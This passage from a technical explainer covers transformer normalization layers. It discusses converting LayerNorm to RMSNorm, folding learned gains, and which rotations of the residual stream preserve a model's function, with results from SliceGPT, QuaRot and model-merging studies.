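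The stream is then Px wherever it was x before. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so mean-centering no longer changes anything and N(Px) equals the old L(x). This equality is exact for any ε, because the mean square of Px is the variance of x. Each layer therefore receives the same input as before and computes the same output. The reading matrices and any learned gains and biases of the normalization layers stay the same.

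Suppose a token's embedding is (2, 0, 0, 2) and the first layer writes (1, 1, −1, 3). The sum is (3, 1, −1, 5), which LayerNorm turns into (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). In the converted model, the embedding is (1, −1, −1, 1) and the layer writes (0, 0, −2, 2). The sum is (1, −1, −3, 3), and dividing it by its root mean square, 2.24, gives the same result.

The converted model allows every rotation of the stream, while the original allowed only those that fix e, because the conversion replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Rotating the converted model moves its stream into another hyperplane, where RMSNorm works equally well but LayerNorm would still remove the component along e. SliceGPT applies this conversion before rotating a LayerNorm model. The only remaining effect of mean-centering is that the stream has d − 1 usable dimensions.

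Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so centering the embedding vectors also centers the rows of the unembedding. This doesn't change the logits if the final normalization outputs vectors with zero mean, but a per-coordinate gain or a bias usually gives those vectors a nonzero mean. Keeping the logits unchanged then requires storing two separate matrices or subtracting the mean from each embedding at run time.

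### When the conversion is exact

Guo and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues with the conversion for pre-norm transformers, in 2023, and extend it to arbitrary networks. They call a LayerNorm foldable if centering some earlier weights makes its own subtraction redundant. To test for this, their method traces the input of the LayerNorm backward through the network:

- At a linear layer the search succeeds, because one can center the weights.
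- At an operation whose output always has zero mean it also succeeds.
- Multiplication by a single number preserves a zero mean, so the search continues further back.
- At an addition, the search has to succeed on every branch.
- At anything else, such as ReLU or softmax, it fails.

Joining two vectors end to end also prevents the conversion. Joining (1, 3) and (10, 20) gives a vector with mean 8.5, and centering it yields (−7.5, −5.5, 1.5, 11.5). Centering the parts separately yields (−1, 1, −5, 5). Both results have zero mean, but they differ, so the next layer would compute something else.

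A further condition is that every layer that reads the stream must normalize it first, since centering can otherwise change that layer's input. A standard pre-norm transformer meets this condition because a final normalization precedes the unembedding.

By the strict test, none of the 25 LayerNorms in each of GPT-2, OPT, Phi and a vision transformer is foldable, because Guo and colleagues do not count the embedding as a linear layer, and the embedding is part of the stream at every depth. Adding one explicit mean subtraction after the embedding makes all 25 foldable. If the embedding is a plain table of token vectors, one can do that subtraction in advance. In VMamba, an image model with a different architecture, only 36 of 51 LayerNorms are foldable even with such additions.

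The paper also reports that 24 of the 25 LayerNorms in BERT, a post-norm model, pass the strict test. This result is less certain because the analysis leaves out the gain and bias that follow each normalization. In a post-norm model, their output becomes the stream itself instead of going only into the matrices that read from the stream, as it does in a pre-norm model. The mean of this output is generally not zero, so an exact conversion would need another subtraction.

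The conversion shortened the running time of five language models by about 2% to 12% on an A100 GPU.

Guo and colleagues prove that the equivalence extends to training if the network centers its weights at every step. The gradients then also match those of the LayerNorm model. Dropout breaks the match because it sets random coordinates to zero, and the rest no longer sum to zero. A trained model runs without dropout, so this doesn't affect conversion after training.

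### How much of the stream lies along the all-ones direction

Removing the all-ones direction would matter most if models stored much along it. Gupta and colleagues measured this on their million Wikipedia tokens by computing the angle between each stream vector and the all-ones vector, before and after every normalization layer. If θ is the angle before normalization, cos θ equals the mean of the coordinates divided by their root mean square, so at 90 degrees the mean is zero and there is nothing to subtract.

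The table gives the average angle before normalization and its standard deviation. The last column is 57.3/√d degrees, the approximate standard deviation for randomly oriented vectors of the same width d.

| Model | Normalization | Width | Angle to all-ones (degrees) | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 1,600 | 101.48 ± 3.20 | 1.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.63 ± 1.84 | 1.3 |
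| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 2,048 | 89.88 ± 1.84 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 88.74 ± 1.68 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 4,096 | 89.27 ± 1.58 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 89.47 ± 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 90.01 ± 0.15 | 0.9 |

In six of the seven models, the stream is on average nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant when a trained model runs, and they recommend RMSNorm.

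An average angle of 90 degrees doesn't show that every vector has zero mean, because positive and negative means can cancel. But the spreads are also small, and a vector 3 degrees from perpendicular has only 0.3% of its squared length along e.

GPT-2 XL is the exception. At its average angle, the mean of the coordinates is about −0.2 times their root mean square, so about 4% of the squared length lies along e, and deleting that component shortens the vector by about 2%. Two raw stream vectors from this model that are perpendicular apart from this shared component have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, even though LayerNorm removes the component before any layer uses it. Centering the vectors before comparing them avoids the problem.

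The near-right angles in the other LayerNorm models are weaker evidence than they look, because one would expect them whether or not centering is useful. Moving the stream along e changes no output of a LayerNorm model, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream has no component along e. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the amount a writing matrix puts in that direction at its random initial value. A matrix that also serves as the unembedding is an exception, and Adam can change this amount too.

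The Llama results are more informative, since these models could have used the all-ones direction without their normalization removing it. Yet their vectors stay closer to perpendicular to it than random vectors would, with about a sixth of the spread. Gupta and colleagues remark on the smaller variance but do not explain it. They also measured only angles. They did not remove the subtraction from a trained LayerNorm model and measure the effect on its predictions, which would have tested redundancy directly and been particularly useful for GPT-2 XL.

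The same study suggests that the gain and bias usually turn vectors far more than centering does. The average angle between a stream vector and its normalized version ranges from 11 to 53 degrees across the seven models. Removing a vector's component along e turns it by the difference between 90 degrees and its angle to e, which is around 11 degrees in GPT-2 XL and typically a degree or two in the other LayerNorm models. In the Llama models, which don't subtract the mean, the gain alone produces angles of 17 to 25 degrees.

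### What projection and scaling do for attention

Brody and colleagues asked how each half of LayerNorm helps the attention layer that follows. A token's key is a matrix times its normalized vector, so an attention head in effect takes the dot product of a single vector q with every token's normalized vector.

After mean-centering, all of those vectors are perpendicular to e. If q points along e, every token scores zero, so the softmax gives all tokens the same weight and the head computes a plain average, which is useful for counting. Brody and colleagues tested this on a task where the model has to output the most frequent token type in a sequence. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and a width of 8, ten times with standard LayerNorm and ten times without the centering.

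Both versions learned the task, but the one without centering needed three times as many training steps. In the models with centering, q turned toward the all-ones direction during training, as the explanation predicts.

This is evidence that centering made averaging easier to learn, but the network can average without it. A query of zero also gives every token the same score under any normalization. Brody and colleagues observe that a linear layer before the normalization could perform the projection.

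Scaling solves a different problem, which is that some keys can never get the highest attention score. If three tokens have the key vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), the middle one is the average of the other two, so for any query its score is the average of theirs and never the highest. The same holds for any vector strictly inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them. Brody and colleagues call such keys unselectable. Scaling all vectors to the same length puts them on a sphere, where no point lies inside the hull of the rest.

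To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a four-layer language model on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, again with a width of 8, and examined the inputs to attention on text from a question-answering dataset. Without scaling, 51.0% of the keys in the first layer were unselectable, as were 32.2%, 34.7% and 36.8% in the next three. With scaling, none were, and the model had a lower loss on both training and test data.

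RMSNorm also scales vectors, so it too prevents unselectable keys. The only advantage of LayerNorm over RMSNorm that these experiments support is faster learning on the majority task.

That advantage may not carry over to large models. At width 8, a randomly oriented vector has on average an eighth of its squared length along e, so removing that component changes the vector considerably. At width 4,096, the share is about 0.02%. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the projection can help a network with 8 coordinates and make almost no difference to one with thousands. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that the effects appear mainly in small models. They suggest that a wide model can find other ways to compute a majority, and that its keys are less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others.

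### Training with and without centering

Measurements on finished models cannot settle whether centering helps during training. The success of the Llama models shows that a transformer can do without centering, but these models differ from the LayerNorm models in many other ways. Controlled comparisons are more useful, and in their original experiments Zhang and Sennrich found little difference in quality with and without centering.

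Guo and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 and found that the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm affects the size of the activations. They trained plain MLPs of 6, 15 and 35 layers to classify small images, and networks of 65 and 100 layers with skip connections to classify handwritten digits. LayerNorm kept the length of the final layer's input within a narrower range throughout training than RMSNorm did. With RMSNorm, the length rose sharply at the last layer in the networks without skip connections. Despite this difference in stability, all the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data.

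Their transformer experiments compared LayerNorm, ordinary RMSNorm, and RMSNorm with weights centered at every step. The centered version would match LayerNorm exactly without dropout and similar operations. On a small translation dataset, ordinary RMSNorm fell behind the other two after the first 100 of 1,000 passes through the data, and LayerNorm finished slightly ahead of the centered version. On a news classification task, ordinary RMSNorm again did worse than the other two during training.

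The centered version did best in the remaining comparisons. An image classifier averaged 57.27% accuracy with LayerNorm, 57.08% with RMSNorm and 57.77% with centered weights over three runs. A language model with 350 million parameters, pre-trained with LayerNorm and then fine-tuned to follow instructions, had test losses of 0.2553, 0.2526 and 0.2430, respectively. The centered version was designed to reproduce LayerNorm, but in both cases its result was further from LayerNorm's than ordinary RMSNorm's was. Differences of this size may therefore come from dropout or chance, and they are weak evidence for or against centering.

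## Learned gains: when they single out coordinates and when they can be folded away

The last step of a normalization layer multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Unequal gains distinguish one coordinate from another, while dividing by the length and subtracting the mean do not. In a standard pre-norm transformer, one can move the gains into the matrices that read the normalized vector, and then every rotation of the residual stream is possible again. Some recent designs have gains that no neighboring matrix can absorb.

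### A gain stretches vectors along the coordinate axes

Multiplying each coordinate of a normalized vector n by its gain is the same as multiplying n by D = diag(g), the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The earlier example used x = (3, 4) and a 45-degree rotation. With a gain of (2, 1), normalization turns x into (0.85, 1.13), the gain turns that into (1.70, 1.13), and the rotation then gives (0.4, 2.0). If the rotation comes first, normalization gives (−0.2, 1.4) and the gain turns that into (−0.4, 1.4), which differs from the first result in both direction and length.

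To see which rotations commute with D, compare the entries of the two products. The entry in row i and column j is gᵢRᵢⱼ for DR and Rᵢⱼgⱼ for RD. These are equal only if

(gᵢ − gⱼ) Rᵢⱼ = 0

So R can mix two coordinates only if they have the same gain. If all d gains differ, R is diagonal and can only flip the signs of coordinates.

In Riechers's geometric description, normalized vectors lie on a sphere before the gain, and the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid whose principal axes are the coordinate axes. A per-coordinate gain therefore privileges the basis in the architectural sense. LayerNorm's outputs, before the bias is added, occupy only a flat slice of this ellipsoid. The gain tilts the slice, making it perpendicular to (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) instead of the all-ones direction.

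### Folding the gain and bias into the reading matrices

Let V be a matrix that reads the normalized vector, with bias c, and let b be the bias of the normalization layer. The reading layer computes

V(Dn + b) + c = (VD)n + (Vb + c)

The same result comes from a normalization layer with no gain or bias, if we make two replacements:

- V becomes VD, so column i of V is multiplied by gᵢ
- c becomes c + Vb

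The gains must be folded into every matrix that takes the normalization layer's output as input, including both input matrices in the gated MLPs of models such as Llama 2. Normalization layers can have different gains, because each layer's gains are folded into different matrices. Folding in a LayerNorm's bias can add a bias to a layer that had none. For example, when the final LayerNorm's bias b is folded into the unembedding U, it becomes Ub, which adds a constant to each token's logit.

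After folding, the normalization commutes with every rotation, and a reading matrix can cancel the rotation as before:

VDRᵀ N(Rx) = VD N(x)

For example, suppose a reading matrix has the row (1, −1). In the original model, this row turns (1.70, 1.13) into 0.57. Folding the gain (2, 1) into the row changes it to (2, −1), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 0.71). This new row again gives 0.57 when applied to the rotated and normalized vector (−0.2, 1.4).

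The folding has to come before the rotation, because rotating V and then multiplying by D would give VRᵀD instead of VDRᵀ. Ashkboos and colleagues follow this order in QuaRot, as does *ConQuR* (2026), a quantization method that optimizes its rotations.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) combine this step with centering the writing matrices in LayerNorm models, which lets them rotate the residual stream without changing a model's output. Averaging the weights of two independently trained models usually gives a much worse model, partly because the two use different bases. Theus and colleagues rotate one model's residual stream to match the other's, and also match up the neurons and attention heads. For vision transformers and GPT-2 models, they found straight paths between the two sets of weights along which the loss rises little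 or not at all. Because they aligned several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the rotation contributed.

Folding requires fixed gains, which rules out adaptive layers such as AdaLN.

### When the unembedding shares the embedding matrix

If a model shares one matrix E between embedding and unembedding, folding the gain of the last normalization into the unembedding means the model has to store two matrices. The logits are ED N(y), where y is the final stream vector and D is the gain. Folding changes the unembedding to ED, but the embedding has to remain E because its output enters the stream without passing through this gain. For example, with a gain of (2, 1), a token with the row (1, 2) would need (1, 2) as its embedding and (2, 2) as its unembedding.

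The alternative is to keep one matrix and apply the gain as a separate step. If the shared matrix of the rotated model is ERᵀ, the separate step has to multiply by M = RDRᵀ:

(ERᵀ)(RDRᵀ)(R N(y)) = ED N(y)

M is generally a full d-by-d matrix instead of d gains. It takes much less memory than a second embedding matrix if the vocabulary is much larger than d, but adds a matrix multiplication for every token.

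Folding therefore doesn't erase the original axes from such a model. The unembedding of the folded and rotated model equals its embedding times M, so anyone who has both can solve for M, provided the embedding has d independent columns. The eigenvectors of M, the directions that it only scales, are the rotated images of the original coordinate axes. If several coordinates have equal final gains, M doesn't determine their individual axes. Sharing the matrix thus gives the model a privileged basis, but only through the relation between its embedding and unembedding.

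### Normalized queries and keys

Many recent models also normalize queries and keys just before computing attention scores. According to *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on a small language model, queries and keys can grow without limit during training without this normalization, and the resulting large scores saturate the softmax. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the normalization made training more stable and slightly improved the loss, but reduced training speed by almost 10%.

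It places no restriction on rotating the residual stream, because the queries and keys stay the same.

It does restrict changes of basis inside an attention head. Without it, as Theus and colleagues note, one can apply any invertible matrix to a head's keys and a compensating one to its queries. With it, the score between a query q and a key k is proportional to

(D_q N(q)) · (D_k N(k)) = N(q)ᵀ D_q D_k N(k)

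where D_q and D_k contain the gains. No weight matrix follows that could absorb them. Moving D_q back into the query matrix doesn't work either, because it would change the length of q and therefore the divisor. One can merge the two gains into one, but not remove them. Unless the products of the query and key gains are equal for all coordinates, the head's coordinates are privileged.

*IMU-1* replaces per-coordinate gains with a single learned number for the whole attention score, so rotating queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged.

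Rotary position embeddings turn query and key coordinates in pairs. They are applied after the gains and commute with them only if both coordinates in a pair have the same gain. If the gains differ, one can't even merge the query gains with the key gains. Rotary embeddings also prevent Ashkboos and colleagues from building a general rotation into the query and key matrices, so they rotate the queries and keys after applying the embeddings, while the model runs.

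### Normalized outputs: gains that act on the stream

In OLMo 2, a layer's output passes through the normalization before joining the stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the attention step as

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

This, together with query and key normalization, reduced a measure of sudden gradient jumps from 0.108 to 0.069. It also makes the gains act directly on what the layer adds to the stream.

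Let a be the raw output of the attention or MLP layer, so the model adds D N(a) to the stream. The rotated model should add RD N(a). But if we rotate the writing matrix, the raw output becomes Ra, and the model adds D N(Ra) = DR N(a). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this rotation changes the function, since DR and RD generally differ. We can't move D forward into the next reading matrices, because they also read x, which has not passed through this gain, or back into the writing matrix, because that changes the divisor.

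One might still hope that some other choice of gains and weights would work. The following derivation from the definitions shows which rotations remain possible. Allow any new nonzero gains D′, and multiply the writing matrix by any invertible matrix B. We then need

D′ N(Ba) = RD N(a)

for every vector a. Leaving ε aside, this is equivalent to

D′Ba = (‖Ba‖ / ‖a‖) · RDa

So (RD)⁻¹D′B sends every vector to a multiple of itself, which is only possible if the ratio of lengths is a constant c. That makes B equal to cQ for some orthogonal Q, and the condition becomes D′Q = RD. Multiplying each side by its own transpose gives

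D′² = RD²Rᵀ

The left side is diagonal, so the right side must be too. If all the gains differ in absolute value, R must be a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip some of their signs. If some gains are equal in absolute value, R can also rotate those coordinates among themselves.

Models of this type therefore have a privileged basis that folding cannot remove. How strongly it affects them depends on how unequal the gains are. Rotating such a model in general requires replacing D with the full matrix RDRᵀ, which adds a d-by-d multiplication for every normalized output.

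Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each layer. One can fold away the input gains but not the output gains, assuming the output gains are per-coordinate, as is usual. Post-norm transformers have a similar problem, because their gains act on the whole residual stream after each addition.

Such gains may not be necessary. OLMo 2's predecessor, OLMo-0424, used a LayerNorm without learned gains or biases, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports no difference between this LayerNorm and RMSNorm in direct comparisons. A single scalar gain on each output would also keep the rotation freedom.

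For a single token, one can treat the divisor as a constant and multiply each component's output by the gain over that divisor. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) does this to measure what individual attention heads contribute in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Reconstructing a layer's output from its heads gave 3.05 without this factor and 0.9999 with it, where 1 is exact. The factor differs between tokens, so it can be used for analysis but can't be folded into a fixed set of weights.

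### The symmetries that remain if the gains stay in place

Suppose we keep the gains of the ordinary pre-norm model in its normalization layers, so that they can move with their coordinates but can't be folded into other weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) determines which rotations are possible in this case.

Rotating the normalized vector turns the gain matrix D into RDRᵀ. This matrix can be stored as d separate gains only if it is diagonal, and it must be diagonal for every normalization layer that reads the stream. A rotation can therefore mix two coordinates only if they have equal gains in every such layer. If no two coordinates meet this condition, only signed permutations remain.

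For example, a quarter-turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3). If the gains also swap places, from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the output goes from (1.70, 1.13) to (−1.13, 1.70), which is the original output after the same quarter-turn. The gains never change sign. There are 2^d · d! signed permutations of d coordinates, but unlike the rotations, they don't form a continuous family.

Sweeney finds that with LayerNorm, the coordinates must either all flip sign or all keep it. One can reorder the coordinates, and one can flip all their signs if the LayerNorm bias changes sign too. Flipping only some of them changes the mean. For example, changing (3, 1, −1, 5) to (3, 1, −1, −5) changes the mean from 2 to −0.5. Centering the writing matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm, makes independent sign flips possible again.

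This classification covers only maps that preserve length. LayerNorm also permits shears that add a multiple of the all-ones vector to the stream. These are still possible with explicit gains, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies the gain.

Sweeney tested the permitted changes on seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and no logit changed by more than 0.00013. When he flipped the signs of coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the largest logit change was 105.8.

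The theorem requires that no two coordinates have the same gain in every layer. To test this condition, Sweeney compared the exact stored gains in five RMSNorm checkpoints (saved sets of model weights).

| Checkpoint | Most coordinates sharing one gain in a layer | Normalization layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 345 | 33 | 2,048 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 308 | 33 | 2,048 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124 | 65 | 960 |
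| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 108 | 65 | 960 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2 | 45 | 2,048 |

Many coordinates share a gain within a single layer, probably because low-precision formats can represent few distinct values. But no two coordinates have the same gain in every layer, so the condition holds for all five models.

The census doesn't show how strongly the gains single out coordinates. It counts two gains as different even if they differ only in their last digit, when a rotation that mixes their coordinates would barely change the output. Gupta and colleagues found that the gains in the Llama models turn stream vectors by large angles, which is better evidence that the gains are substantially unequal.

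### Adapters, top-ten lists and optimizer states

A relabeled model has the same outputs, but anything that refers to its coordinates must change too. Sweeney demonstrated this with a LoRA adapter, which fine-tunes a frozen weight matrix W by adding a product BA of two narrow matrices. If W reads the stream, relabeling the stream by R requires changing A to ARᵀ.

He trained adapters to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, applied a random signed permutation to the underlying model, and transferred each adapter in three ways. The table shows the accuracy.

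| Model | Original model with adapter | Relabeled model without adapter | Adapter copied unchanged | Adapter reordered, signs ignored | Adapter reordered with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.945 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.523 | 0.944 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.950 |

The correct transfer has to work because it is an exact symmetry, and the difference between 0.945 and 0.944 is a single example. The accuracy lost without the signs is more informative. On Qwen, the adapter with every coordinate in the right place but half the signs wrong did no better than no adapter. Flipping a random half of a vector's signs makes it, on average, perpendicular to the original, so the update no longer reads the right direction.

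Lists of important coordinates are just as fragile, because they depend on how the model is stored. Sweeney made steering vectors for TinyLlama, which change the model's behavior when added to the stream, and then relabeled the coordinates of both the model and the vectors. The vectors' effects on sentiment, flattery and refusal changed by less than 0.00003 on average, but the indices of a vector's ten largest coordinates were almost all different after relabeling.

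Adam's internal state is also tied to particular coordinates. For each weight, the optimizer stores a running average of the gradient and another of its square. Under a signed permutation, the averages of the gradient move and change sign with the weights, while the averages of the squares only move. Updating the averages of the squares for a general rotation would require averages of products of different gradient entries, which Adam doesn't store. Sweeney derived these rules algebraically but did not test them by resuming a training run.

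Signs also matter when matching two relabeled models. Common methods pair the coordinates whose activity has the highest correlation. A coordinate with a reversed sign has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so these methods rank the correct match last. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, matching by correlation recovered about half the true pairs, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation recovered all of them.

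### Do coordinates keep their identity through training?

The relabelings in these tests were artificial. Sweeney also compared public checkpoints to see whether coordinates correspond in models that were trained separately.

Fine-tuning largely preserves a model's basis. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical version, 96.2% of coordinates best matched the same coordinate in the other model. Between several base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all of them did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in every coordinate, but matched Qwen2-1.5B, which came from an earlier pretraining run, in only 0.2%. Fine-tuning evidently changes the weights too little to alter the basis, although the algebra doesn't require a fine-tuned model to keep its parent's.

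Coordinates generally don't correspond across separate pretraining runs. Sweeney tried to predict the stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B from that of Qwen2-1.5B on new text. The best signed permutation had an R² of −0.722, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. A general rotation reached 0.146 and an unrestricted linear map 0.467, so most of the difference between the two streams isn't a rotation either.

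In the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of the two models, 28 of 896 coordinates did have a stable partner, meaning the same best match on encyclopedia text, math problems and code. Ten of these pairs had opposite signs. Pushing a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other changed the outputs in similar ways. For those 10 pairs, the changes had a correlation of 0.185 when the pushes accounted for the sign and −0.010 when they didn't, so the signs appear to be real. But even two randomly oriented streams would have some pairs that match better than others, so these matches are weak evidence that the same coordinates emerge in every training run.

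### Privilege in the function and in the stored parameters

Whether the gains of an ordinary pre-norm model privilege its coordinates depends on whether one asks about the function or about the stored parameters.

For the function, folding gives a clear answer. Take a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, fold its gains and rotate it by any R. Then choose arbitrary new gains H, none of them zero, and undo them in the reading matrices, which become VDRᵀH⁻¹. A reading layer computes

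VDRᵀH⁻¹ · H N(Rx) = VD N(x)

which is what it computed originally. The new model is again a standard transformer with per-coordinate gains, but these lie along completely different axes. Its outputs are identical, so nothing about the function shows which of the two sets of axes is the original one.

This doesn't contradict Sweeney's theorem, which allows gains to move only with their coordinates. He says explicitly that the theorem describes changes of this kind, not all sets of weights that compute the same function.

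The stored parameters have preferred axes, and some operations depend on them, such as setting one coordinate of the stream to zero. After a general rotation, the equivalent operation removes a direction spread over many coordinates. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that turn every such edit into another single-coordinate edit.

Rotations can still be a good way to combine whole models, because averaging works in any basis the two models share. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks and averaged their weights, and the result had 91.2% accuracy on news classification. When he relabeled one copy's coordinates with a signed permutation before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Matching the two copies with a signed permutation restored it to 91.3%, and folding away the gains and matching with a general rotation restored it to 90.6%.

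Folding leaves the function unchanged but affects further training. If plain gradient descent updates V while the gains stay fixed, column i of the combined matrix VD changes as if its learning rate were gᵢ² times the rate used to train the folded matrix directly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* finds a similar effect for adapters. PiSSA, which trains the strongest components of a weight matrix and freezes the rest, divides the matrix differently after folding. Block OFT, which multiplies a weight matrix by learned rotations of small groups of coordinates, can reach a different set of matrices after folding unless the gains are equal within each group.

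The gains can thus influence training in ways that depend on the axes, and folding them afterwards doesn't undo this.

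## What rotating trained models has shown

Researchers have rotated trained models to compress them and to compare separately trained models. They have also inserted rotations during training. Compressed models work well in bases very different from the one training produced, but the evidence that separately trained models are rotated copies of each other is much weaker.

### Deleting the least active directions

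SliceGPT makes the residual stream narrower by deleting the principal components with the least activity. To find them, Ashkboos and colleagues run sample text through the model and, at each block, add up over all tokens

C = Σ xxᵀ

where x is the normalized stream vector. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the total squared activity along its eigenvector. After the rotation, deleting a component means deleting one row or column from each matrix that reads or writes the stream.

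The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. SparseGPT is an earlier method that sets two of every four weights to zero and keeps the stream's full width.

| Model | Original | 10% of width deleted | 25% of width deleted | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.64 | 29.34 | 37.74 | 45.07 |
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.68 | 10.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 8.69 |
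| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 4.98 |

After losing a quarter of their width, OPT-66B kept 99% of its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, Llama-2-70B kept 96%, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. Brief fine-tuning raised Llama-2-70B to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%. On A100 GPUs, the narrowed Llama-2-70B needed 66% of the original computation.

Ashkboos and colleagues planned to compare SliceGPT with a method that deletes the rows or columns with the smallest norm, but dropped the comparison because that method raised perplexity into the thousands after only a few deletions. This suggests that the stored coordinates are poor units to delete, but the two methods also differ in how they choose what to delete, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the basis.

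A direction with little activity can still have a large effect on the output. Thrash and colleagues therefore also estimate a matrix H, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the stream. For a single direction u of length 1, they minimize

(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

which is activity times sensitivity. SliceGPT's criterion is the special case where H is the identity. Removing many directions at once makes the problem harder, so they use an approximation: they delete the eigenvectors of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalues, where τ sets the balance between the two matrices.

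This helped most when they deleted a large share of the width. With 30% gone, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B was 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the original model. Average accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 47.4% for SliceGPT and 60.6% for the original. With 10% gone, the advantage was less consistent, and on Phi-3 Medium SliceGPT had slightly higher accuracy (72.8% compared with 72.6%).

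### Spreading out large values

QuaRot, also from Ashkboos and colleagues, rotates the stream for nearly the opposite reason. To store a vector in four bits per number, it rescales the vector so that the largest coordinate becomes 7 or −7, then rounds every coordinate to a whole number. A single very large coordinate makes the rounding steps so coarse that the other coordinates round to zero.

For example, take x = (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4). The step size is 14/7 = 2, so rounding gives (14, 0, 0, 0). Now rotate x first, with the matrix

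½ · [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1; 1 1 −1 −1; 1 −1 −1 1]

The result is (7.3, 6.1, 7.5, 7.1), with a step size of only 1.07. Rounding these values and rotating back gives (14.46, 0.54, −0.54, 0.54). This approximately preserves the small coordinates and cuts the total error by about half.

QuaRot rotates the residual stream by a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips. The entries of this matrix all have the same absolute value, so it spreads each coordinate evenly across all coordinates. At a width of 4,096, it turns a value of 64 in one coordinate into a contribution of 1 or −1 to every coordinate. QuaRot also rotates vectors inside the attention and MLP layers, where some of the rotations have to run as extra steps.

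With weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in four bits, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10 for Llama-2-7B and from 3.32 to 3.79 for Llama-2-70B. SmoothQuant, which rescales coordinates but doesn't mix them, reached 83.12 on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose more for the Llama 3 models, from 6.14 to 8.16 with 8 billion parameters and from 2.86 to 6.66 with 70 billion.

Replacing the Hadamard matrix with a general random rotation gave a perplexity of 7.45 on Llama-2-7B and 4.07 on Llama-2-70B. The choice of rotation therefore matters a good deal after rounding, though it makes no difference before. This is a reason to optimize the rotation, as ConQuR does.

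### Why a useful basis need not be meaningful

SliceGPT rotates a model to concentrate activity in as few coordinates as possible, then deletes the least active ones. QuaRot rotates it to spread activity over all coordinates, then rounds the values. Neither rotation changes the function the model computes. The success of either method therefore shows that its basis suits deletion or rounding, but does not show that the model represents separate properties of its input along those axes.

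QuaRot's basis is largely random, so nobody would expect its coordinates to have individual meanings. Principal components are more tempting to interpret, but they don't have to match a model's features either. Suppose that a model represents two features by the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that each token has exactly one of them, with equal frequency and strength. The principal components are then proportional to the sum and the difference of the two directions:

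(0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89)

Neither component is a feature. Unlike principal components, features don't have to be perpendicular, and a residual stream of width d has only d principal components even if the model represents more features than that. The components also depend on the sample text and, as Ashkboos and colleagues found, change from block to block.

### Rotating one trained model to match another

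Any rotation of a single model is an exact symmetry, which holds for every input and requires no data. How closely a rotation can turn one model into another has to be measured.

Theus and colleagues, who align two models before averaging their weights, measure the remaining mismatch by the loss barrier. They mix the weights in varying proportions and record how far the loss rises above the corresponding mixture of the two original losses. The largest rise is the barrier. Their initial rotation Q of the second model's stream minimizes

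‖A − BQ‖²

where A and B contain the two models' weights along the stream, with one stream vector per row. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. A second version, learned matching, starts from this solution and adjusts the alignment to reduce the loss of the mixed model.

The experiments used image classifiers of width 256 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and GPT-2-style language models of width 512 on books. One comparison helps isolate the effect of rotation because it uses learned matching but only allows the stream's coordinates to be reordered.

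| Alignment | CIFAR-10 barrier | CIFAR-100 barrier | Language model barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Rotation, from weights alone | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering removed most of the barrier, but only a rotation reduced it to zero for the image models. Learning mainly refined the rotation and barely changed the matching of heads and neurons.

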